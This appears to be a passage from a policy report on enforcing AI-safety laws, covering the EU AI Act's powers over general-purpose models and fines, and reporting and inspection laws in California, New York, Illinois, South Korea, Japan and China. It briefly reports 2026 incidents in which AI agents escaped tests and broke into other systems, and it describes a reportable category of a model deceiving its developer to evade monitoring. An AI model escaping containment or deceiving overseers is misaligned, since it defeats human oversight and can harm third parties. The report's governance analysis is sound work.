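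The law firm Weil also advises that the Act generally does not cover a model used only internally, subject to the two conditions in Recital 97. These conditions could matter a great deal. A model that helps build the developer's commercial products is arguably essential for providing them, and a model that breaks into another company's systems may well affect people's rights.

#### The broad reading

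Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, makes the most detailed case for covering internal use. Pistillo starts from the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for the company's "own use in the Union". A developer does this when it gives its staff in Dublin or Paris an internal coding assistant. The assistant contains a general-purpose model, so under Recital 97 the model counts as being on the market and the duties for models apply. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as protecting only work done before any deployment, whether internal or external, so it would not exempt the model in this case.

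Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly too. The Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research without defining either, so Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from EU chemicals law, based on the scale and purpose of the work. A small model that researchers deliberately made deceptive to study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps make the next commercial model cheaper to run would not. Pistillo concedes that scale is a doubtful test, since some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

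The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, because their examples of placing a model on the market include use for internal processes, according to the law firm Freshfields. However, the argument depends on use "in the Union", so a developer might avoid it by keeping an internal model away from its European staff. It also relies on one part of Recital 97, while another part exempts some internal use.

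#### The Commission's position

The Commission told Soares that a developer must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report on the RubyGems attack, in which models had escaped a test. An unnamed official told Euronews, more narrowly, that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

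These positions are compatible if the Commission means that developers must manage risks throughout development, but officials will normally examine how they did so only after release. Pistillo similarly distinguishes the early duties for a model that the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers internal models at all.

It is harder to argue from the Act's text that an escape brings a model within its scope, because the developer has not supplied the model to anyone, even though an escape may do as much damage as a release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

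The narrow reading seems stronger for a model that is still in training or closed tests, and the broad reading for one that European employees already use in their daily work. Until a court decides, an official who orders access to an unreleased model should expect a challenge.

The AI Office can also learn about such a model indirectly, by testing a released model built on the same base or by using Article 91 to ask how the developer uses its released models internally. Pistillo notes that developers that signed the Code of Practice must describe this internal use in their reports, including any use of a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

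### Powers and staff

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people at the end of July 2026. It may have grown since, because the AI Office was recruiting at the time. Pour Demain proposes at least 160 people by 2030, more than four times as many, but that number covers all supervision of general-purpose models and so may not describe quite the same group.

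The AI Office also has to examine the replies to its information requests and follow up on the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Recent changes to the Act have made the Office responsible for many finished AI systems, including those that form part of very large online platforms. In the hypothetical case above, a narrow test of a single claim took three outside experts and several officials weeks. Developers often replace their models within months, so a slow evaluation may produce findings about a model few people still use.

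Outside experts can only partly help with this. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and many of them have worked for developers. Officials still have to write the access decision, supervise the experts and defend the result. Members of the scientific panel can help, but the panel is advisory. The European Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

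*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Brando Benifei told Soares that the AI Office had the necessary legal powers but needed political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

The AI Office has to test some models for Article 92 to have an effect, but not all of them, because a developer that expects an occasional check has a reason to report its own results carefully. With 36 people, the office would probably do best to test one important claim from a developer's safety report thoroughly instead of repeating the whole evaluation.

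## Ordering mitigation, restriction or withdrawal under EU law

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to change a general-purpose AI model, limit its supply or take it off the EU market. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any measures or fines under these articles, although it had spoken publicly about recalling models.

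### Three kinds of measure

The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- (c) restrict the supply of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

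Although Article 93 calls these measures requests, a developer that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101. But the Commission cannot carry out the measure itself. If a company kept its API open to European customers after a request to withdraw the model, the fine would be the only remedy under these articles.

Point (a) suits simple omissions, which the Commission could order a company to fix without first testing the model. For example, it could order a company to publish the training summary required by Article 53, or order a developer from outside the EU to appoint the EU representative required by Article 54.

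### The missing Article 55

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore cannot use point (a) to order a developer to assess its model's risks, protect the weights or report an incident.

OpenAI, for example, did not report the RubyGems attack. Point (a) gives the Commission no power to order it to file the report, because the duty to report comes from Article 55. The Commission can still request the facts under Article 91 and fine the omission under Article 101, which covers breaches of any relevant provision of the Act. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies, so OpenAI could dispute that it had to report the attack.

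The gap matters more when the Commission wants a developer to repair something. It can fine a company that stores its model weights on badly protected servers, but a fine does not specify the repair. To order the repair under point (b), the Commission would first need an evaluation that included the hosting infrastructure, because testing only the model's abilities would reveal nothing about the servers.

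The Commission has a partial workaround when safety tests are missing. Article 53 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to document its evaluation methods and results. Under point (a), the Commission could order the developer to complete this documentation, and a developer that had never run the tests would then have to run them or admit that it had not.

Lawmakers may have left out Article 55 on purpose, so that officials would have to test a model before telling a company how to manage its risks, or the omission may have been an oversight. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Articles 77, 95, 96, 97, 99 and 111, among others, but it did not change Articles 93 and 101, so the omission remains.

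The same amendments gave the AI Office much stronger powers over finished AI systems, such as chatbots. For these systems, the office can inspect business premises and order any measures needed for compliance. It can also charge a company for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. For models, Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines. The AI Office cannot use the new powers to enforce Article 55, because they exist to enforce the rules on systems.

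The amendments also added competition law's "simple request" to the Act, again only for systems. A developer that receives a letter with this title should check its legal basis, because answering is mandatory under Article 91 but voluntary under the new Article 75a.

### Mitigation after an evaluation

Under point (b), the Commission can order mitigation only on the basis of an evaluation under Article 92. A press report or the developer's own admission is not enough, and another public body's tests probably would not be either. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Unless the AI Office had arranged those tests as an Article 92 evaluation, the results could give it a reason to start one but could not support a mitigation order.

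To have a "serious and substantiated concern", officials need evidence that a court can examine and that points to a systemic risk at EU level. They do not need to prove that the risk exists or show that anyone has been harmed. In the previous section's hypothetical case, the released model completed two of the 20 hacking tasks. Whether that amounts to a systemic risk depends on other facts, such as how many customers can run the model as an agent and whether someone without hacking skills could repeat the two successes.

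If the concern proved justified, the Commission could order the developer to block network tools for customers whose identity it has not checked. The experts could then run the 20 tasks again. The second test matters because a developer can comply with an order to "improve safeguards" without making the model much safer.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Point (c) contains the strongest measures and the fewest written conditions. It mentions neither an evaluation nor a breach of the Act. Read literally, it would let the Commission withdraw a model it had never evaluated, even though the Commission would need an evaluation to order a much milder fix under point (b).

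The courts would probably narrow this difference. Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, requires an authority to choose the least restrictive measure that will work. A developer facing withdrawal would argue that a better filter would have been enough, and the Commission would struggle to rebut this without test results. The Commission therefore has good reason to evaluate the model first, even though point (c) does not require it.

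Point (c) might also make up for some of what point (a) lacks. The Commission could restrict a model until the developer secured its weights, to press the developer to meet an Article 55 duty. Restricting a model is a clumsy way to get its security fixed, but it seems lawful if the danger is serious enough.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. If the definitions carry over, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also involves returning or disabling copies that customers already have. For a model offered through an API, the two have almost the same effect because the developer can cut off every customer at once. A restriction could be narrower. The developer might keep selling the model but switch off its ability to act on a network, or supply it only to customers it has checked.

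Any of these measures would also affect firms that have built products on the model. Cornelißen advises these firms to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate project risk and to write their software so that they can easily change models. The Commission could help by giving them advance notice, if the danger allows it.

### Binding commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the developer of a model with systemic risk then offers to take mitigation measures, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

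Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission accepts commitments, so they are the quickest way to get a specific repair that point (a) does not cover. The developer has to volunteer them, but doing so lets it propose a solution that suits its own engineering, and the Commission must take commitments into account when it sets a fine.

It is less clear whether the European Commission can fine a developer for breaking a commitment. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the developer does not respect its commitments, if the decision to close the proceedings rested on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. But Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine. It lists failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", and a developer could argue that it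 offered the commitment and that nobody requested it. The new rules for AI systems avoid this argument by expressly making a broken commitment punishable.

Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how the commitment is worded. "We will strengthen our test environments" is almost impossible to enforce, but an official can check whether a company has kept a promise to run no agent under test on a machine with an internet connection and to send the AI Office its network records every month. The commitment should also cover the models that replace the current one.

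### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation gives the Commission a faster option. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if three conditions are met:

- The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.
- The Commission has made a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first view points to a breach.
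- The Commission has not yet opened proceedings for a fine.

The breach can concern any part of the Act, including Article 55, and the Commission does not have to evaluate the model first. Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration.

Because of the last condition, the Commission can no longer order interim measures under Article 5(3) once it has opened proceedings for a fine, and would have to use point (c) of Article 93 instead. Officials should therefore decide whether they need interim measures before opening a case.

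It is open to dispute how the power to order interim measures fits with Article 93. The Act does not provide for interim measures against models. The Commission created them in an implementing regulation, which can add detail to a law but not essential new powers. The regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) as its legal basis. Article 101(6) authorises only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines, so a developer could argue that it does not cover a ban on selling its model. By contrast, the legislature wrote the power to order interim measures into the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

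The Commission's best reply is probably that point (c) already allows it to restrict a model and that Article 5(3) only describes how to do so in an emergency. However, the regulation does not cite Article 93 as a legal basis, and Article 93 does not authorise the Commission to adopt implementing rules.

Enforcement is uncertain too, because Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine. An official drafting an emergency order would be wise to base it on both Article 5(3) and Article 93(1)(c), and to explain why the order is necessary and appropriate. If a court rejected the first basis, it might still uphold the second, and the Commission could then fine the provider for failing to comply with an Article 93 measure.

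### How the Commission imposes a fine

Before the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, a developer may already have answered questions, given access to its model and received a request for measures. Opening proceedings does not restrict the model or establish that the developer did anything wrong.

The Commission must then send the developer its preliminary findings and, under the implementing regulation, give it at least 21 days to respond. The written reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

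Once the developer has received the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the developer names in advance, can normally see the unredacted documents but must not share them with the company. This protects rivals or customers that have supplied evidence, but the engineers who know the model best may not see all the evidence against the developer. Neither the developer nor its outside advisers can see internal documents of the Commission, the Board or the scientific panel.

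The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, subject to the restarts and ten-year limit described earlier. If the conduct is continuing, the five years start when it ends. The period pauses while a case about the decision is before the EU courts. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

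A developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has unlimited jurisdiction over the amount. The court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can also challenge a request to withdraw a model, but under the EU treaties a court action does not suspend the measure unless the court orders it, so the developer might win its case long after customers had moved to another product.

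The 21-day period and the rules on access to the file apply to fines, and Article 93 has no similar procedure for withdrawal. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still requires an authority to hear a company before taking a measure against it. The Commission could set a much shorter deadline for that hearing in an urgent case, but skipping the hearing would make the measure easy to challenge in court.

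### Calculating the maximum fine

The ceiling in the European Commission's *Article 101* depends on the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

maximum fine = the larger of (0.03 × annual worldwide turnover) and €15 million

Three percent of €500 million is €15 million, so the fixed amount applies when turnover is below €500 million and the percentage applies when it is higher.

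| Worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5 per cent |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3 per cent |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3 per cent |

The fixed amount affects small developers most. For breaches of the rules on AI systems, Article 99 limits fines on small and medium-sized companies to the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendments extended this limit to somewhat larger firms. Article 101 has no such exception. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could in theory be fined €15 million, though the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

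The same maximum fine applies to supplying misleading information, refusing access and ignoring measures. Christoph's lower figure of 1 per cent probably comes from Article 99(5), which deals with misleading information about AI systems.

Which year's turnover is used can matter for fast-growing companies. If a developer's turnover doubled from €10 billion to €20 billion, the maximum fine would rise from €300 million to €600 million. Article 101 does not specify which event the financial year must precede. In competition cases, it is the year before the Commission's decision, so a slow investigation can raise the maximum fine.

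Even the maximum fine may not be enough to make a large developer withdraw a profitable model. If the company with a turnover of €20 billion earned €3 billion a year from the model in Europe, it would lose more by withdrawing the model for a year than by paying the €600 million fine. The Commission could perhaps fine the company again for continuing to refuse, but it would have to issue new preliminary findings and give the company time to reply. A daily penalty, like the one for AI systems, would put more pressure on the company.

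### What withdrawal cannot undo

Withdrawal works best on a model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers. If the developer has published the weights, it can remove them from its website and stop issuing updates, but it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. Some of those people may have published altered versions under other names. Article 93 applies to the developer and does not give the Commission power over everyone who holds a copy.

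The European Parliament and Council acknowledged a similar limit when they banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. If users bypass the safeguards, the company must take reasonable corrective measures, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on how it released the system, including whether it was open-source. The passage does not apply to Article 93, but a court would probably accept that a developer cannot recall files it no longer controls.

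For open-weight models, the Commission would have to act before release, when its authority over a model is most doubtful. An interim measure could keep the model off the market, but only if the evidence already pointed to a breach.

Withdrawing a closed model has limits as well. It does not repair a network already breached with the model's help or recover stolen weights. People outside the EU can still use the model, including against European targets. A market measure would have done little about the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because the model with the broadest confirmed role was not on the market.

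### The recall statements of September 2026

On 11 September 2026 a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models, require mitigation and, "in extreme cases and where necessary", restrict, withdraw or recall them, according to an AFP report that Cornelißen quotes.

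Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over particular incidents. But Regnier was describing the Commission's powers and did not announce that it would use them. The phrase "in extreme cases", which is not in Article 93, suggests that the Commission sees recall as a last resort, and a court would probably treat it the same way.

Uuk reports that the open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain calls for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. The Act does not require the Commission to take these steps in order. Only mitigation under point (b) depends on an earlier evaluation, and the Commission can pursue a fine without first requesting any measure.

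The Commission now seems to be considering formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that these could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not asked either company to change, restrict or withdraw a model.

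Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. Risk assessment is an Article 55 duty, so the Commission could fine the companies for a failure but could not order them under point (a) to correct it.

Timing may also be a problem, because Article 101 began to apply on 2 August 2026, after both the RubyGems attack in May and the Hugging Face break-in in July. The companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that carried no fine when it happened. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued after that date, for example that a company still had not reported an incident or corrected its risk assessment.

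## Using reporting and inspection laws in US states and in Asia

Outside the EU, most lawmakers have given officials weaker powers over developers. California, New York and Illinois require the developers of the largest models to report on themselves. South Korea lets officials inspect a company they suspect of a breach, and Japan relies on advice. China goes furthest by having officials examine a service before the public can use it, although they look mainly at the content of its answers.

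An official working under any of these laws needs to know what the developer must report, whether the state may inspect the model or order changes to it, and what penalties the developer faces for refusing.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, contains the enacted text. The Act covers "frontier models", which it defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

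A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use. The law sets no standard for how the company handles them. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which means risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

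As under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer writes its own rules, so they may be lax. Once it publishes a rule, breaking it is a violation, but the developer can loosen the rule first if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

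An official can use these public documents to build a case without access to the model. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outsiders will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, but its transparency report for the latest model mentions no outside testers. The Attorney General could ask the company to explain, and sue if it had broken its promise.

#### What goes to the Office of Emergency Services

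Developers confidentially send two kinds of report to California's Office of Emergency Services. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. These summaries give California information about models before release, the stage at which the EU's powers are most doubtful. However, the duty is only to summarise "any assessment", so how much the state learns depends on how much the developer has assessed.

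The other is the incident report. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
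- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's list of reportable incidents is short. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 injured nobody, as far as is known, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it to the state only if the agent had deceived the company to escape and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers do not have to report even the theft of a leading model's weights until someone is hurt, unless the theft fits another item on the list.

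The office must review what developers send and may review reports from the public. It can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. California's public records law does not apply to any of these reports. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised and aggregated summary each year.

#### Where verification is missing

SB 53 gives no official the power to test a model, demand access to it or order the developer to change it. The only sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the Attorney General must seek in court. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.005 per cent for one that takes in $20 billion. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report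 incidents but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it fails to.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports this. The Attorney General could obtain a company's internal documents during a lawsuit, but first needs some reason to suspect a breach.

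That makes employees important, but the law gives special protections only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models and spots a false statement in a transparency report would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protections cover disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager, but not to the Office of Emergency Services. That office receives companies' incident reports, but may therefore get employees' accounts late or never.

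*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California is carrying out the law, gives a more sympathetic account. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what the companies claim. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the report has ties to both government and industry.

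"Verify" seems too strong a word for a law that gives no power of inspection. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also treat some basic design choices as open: which companies such laws should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. If the purpose is to gather evidence, the quality of the reports matters more than the small size of the fines, but outsiders cannot judge that quality while the reports stay confidential.

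California is considering mandatory audits by outside evaluators. Johnson (2026) writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the whole text, so older summaries may describe the earlier version. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53 word for word, including the computing and revenue thresholds, the framework, the transparency report and the four kinds of critical incident.

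New York gives developers much less time to report an incident. They have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has, so they cannot delay the deadline by putting off their own conclusion. Developers also need the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas in California they can set the schedule themselves.

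The New York law creates a supervising office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office. The statement names the company's owners and the people who will answer official questions, and the developer must renew it every two years. Developers also pay proportionate shares of the office's running costs, so the office avoids yearly budget disputes but depends financially on the companies it supervises.

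This requirement resembles a licence, except that the Act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. A developer that operates without a statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus its unpaid share of costs, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, a trivial sum for a company of this size. The Attorney General can separately sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

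The office can write new rules, which SB 53 allows only in a narrow form. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that these rules may add reporting or publication duties, such as providing information after an incident. The office could use them to ask for the records that California's short incident form leaves out. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". That would probably take another law, because it would be harder for the office to extend its rulemaking power to safety features.

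The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 and has since opened registration under the name Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul also set up a state research centre that month to examine whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre could give New York the technical staff that a reporting office lacks, but the RAISE Act does not require developers to give it access to their models.

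The states could also learn from each other's reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The Act lets the office share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies at its discretion.

### Audits in Illinois

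In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require someone other than the developer to check compliance. Each large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

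An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which no official in California can do routinely. But a compliance audit may not include retesting the model, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives officials a power of inspection that the American states lack. The safety duties in Article 32 apply to "high-performance" systems, and the computing threshold is again 10^26 operations. (Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives this as operations per second, but it is the total used in training.) Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

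If the ministry suspects a breach or receives a complaint, it can open a fact-finding investigation under Article 40. It can demand documents or send officials to the company's premises to examine records and other materials. The Act does not expressly provide for running tests on a model, and it does not list kinds of access as the EU does. An inspector who wanted a version of the model without safeguards would have to argue that it counts as relevant material.

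Asia Business Daily reported that the draft decree of September 2025 would let the ministry skip investigating a complaint if it already had enough evidence, or if the complainant was seeking personal gain or trying to obstruct official work.

If the ministry finds a violation in its investigation, it can order the company to correct the violation or suspend the service. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $21,000. Breaching the safety duties does not immediately lead to a fine. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists the three violations punishable under Article 43(1): failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a corrective order.

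Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists refusing an inspection as grounds for a fine. The Chambers summary does not, and it seems safer to rely on because it cites the article of the Act. If it is right, a company could turn inspectors away without an immediate fine, and the ministry would have to establish a violation without the company's records before it could issue an order.

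For now the ministry is hardly using these powers, having announced a grace period of at least one year from January 2026. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that there would be no investigations or sanctions during this period, which the government might extend. The US International Trade Administration describes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Until the grace period ends, officials will mostly advise companies, much as Japanese officials do permanently.

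### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Under Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, the government must gather information about AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information. The Act has no penalties, computing threshold, safety framework or fixed duty to report incidents.

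Article 7 obliges businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. An official can therefore ask a developer what happened and cite this duty, but the Act provides no sanction if the developer does not reply. Officials cannot compel access to a model or order a change to it.

The Japanese government still has some influence. It can publish its findings, and a company that does business in Japan may not want ministers to criticise it in public. Other laws, including those on copyright and personal data, still apply, with their own penalties. This approach works when a company is willing to fix a problem once someone points it out, but it works poorly when the dispute is over information the company wants to keep secret, because the company decides what to show.

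### China's rules for generative AI services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

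The provider first assesses the model itself or hires someone to do it. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 sets out what this involves. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Staff put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The regional office of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, then normally also questions the model before the filing goes through.

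Officials can also inspect providers after release. Article 19 of the Measures requires a provider under inspection to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its rules for labelling data and how its algorithms work, and to give inspectors the technical and data support they need. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. This power is closer to the EU's than anything in the American laws, and officials can use it without first requesting documents. But the Measures do not specify the form of access, so it is unclear whether "technical support" includes access to the model's weights.

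The authorities can order a provider to correct a violation and, if it refuses or the case is serious, to suspend the service. Fines come from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, and depend on which one the provider broke. If a foreign service does not comply, the regulator can have it blocked.

### The laws compared

| Law | What the developer must report | May officials open the model? | May they order changes? | Penalty |
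|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries; incidents within 15 days | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, plus a disclosure statement; incidents within 72 hours | No | No, but the office can add reporting duties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
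| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Safety and incident information; yearly outside audit from 2028 | No, a private auditor checks compliance | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Results of risk management above 10^26 operations | They may inspect premises and records on suspicion; model tests are not mentioned | Yes, correction or suspension | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order; grace period until at least January 2027 |
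| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Nothing fixed; a general duty to cooperate | Only if the company agrees | No, only advice | None |
| China, Interim Measures | Security assessment and algorithm filing before public release | Yes, before release and in later inspections | Yes, correction or suspension | Suspension, and fines under other laws |

### Self-reporting and state testing

Under a self-reporting law, officials learn at most what the developer knows about its own model. If a company's testers stopped too early, even an accurate report will repeat their mistake, and officials in California or New York have no means to notice. A state that tests the model itself can find something the developer missed. It can also catch a developer that is lying, which under a reporting law happens only by chance or through a whistleblower.

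Testing is useful only for the risks officials choose to test for. The 31 risks in the Chinese document are mostly about unacceptable content, such as political material, discrimination and infringements of other people's rights. A model could pass all of those tests and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. California's law includes no tests, but it requires companies to write about this kind of danger.

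Self-reporting can also cover a model before its release. China's Measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public, so inspectors there have no role while a company uses a model internally. California's summaries do cover internal use. If an unreleased model escaped from a test and attacked another company, as happened in 2026, the Chinese filing rules would not apply. A Californian official might have received a summary of the risk beforehand, and could ask the developer why it had left out the possibility of an escape.

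Reporting also costs less than inspection and needs only a few staff, which may be why the American states began with it. The EU's law combines reporting and inspection, but none of these six requires detailed reports on dangerous capabilities and also gives a clear power to check them by examining the model. South Korea has early versions of both, but its maximum fine is about $21,000, so a large developer could refuse to comply and treat the fine as a minor expense.

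The computing threshold is a weakness in both South Korea's law and the American state laws. It is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computing power they have used, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting model is. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, models that legislators meant to cover may fall below 10^26 operations and outside these duties. California partly addresses this by requiring its Department of Technology, from January 2027, to recommend each year whether to update the definition, although only the legislature can change it.

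## Testing where no statute compels access: the United Kingdom and the United States

No statute requires a developer to let the British government or the US federal government test its model. Both have tested leading models before release because the developers agreed. In June 2026 the US government also forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit a launch, without any law written for AI.

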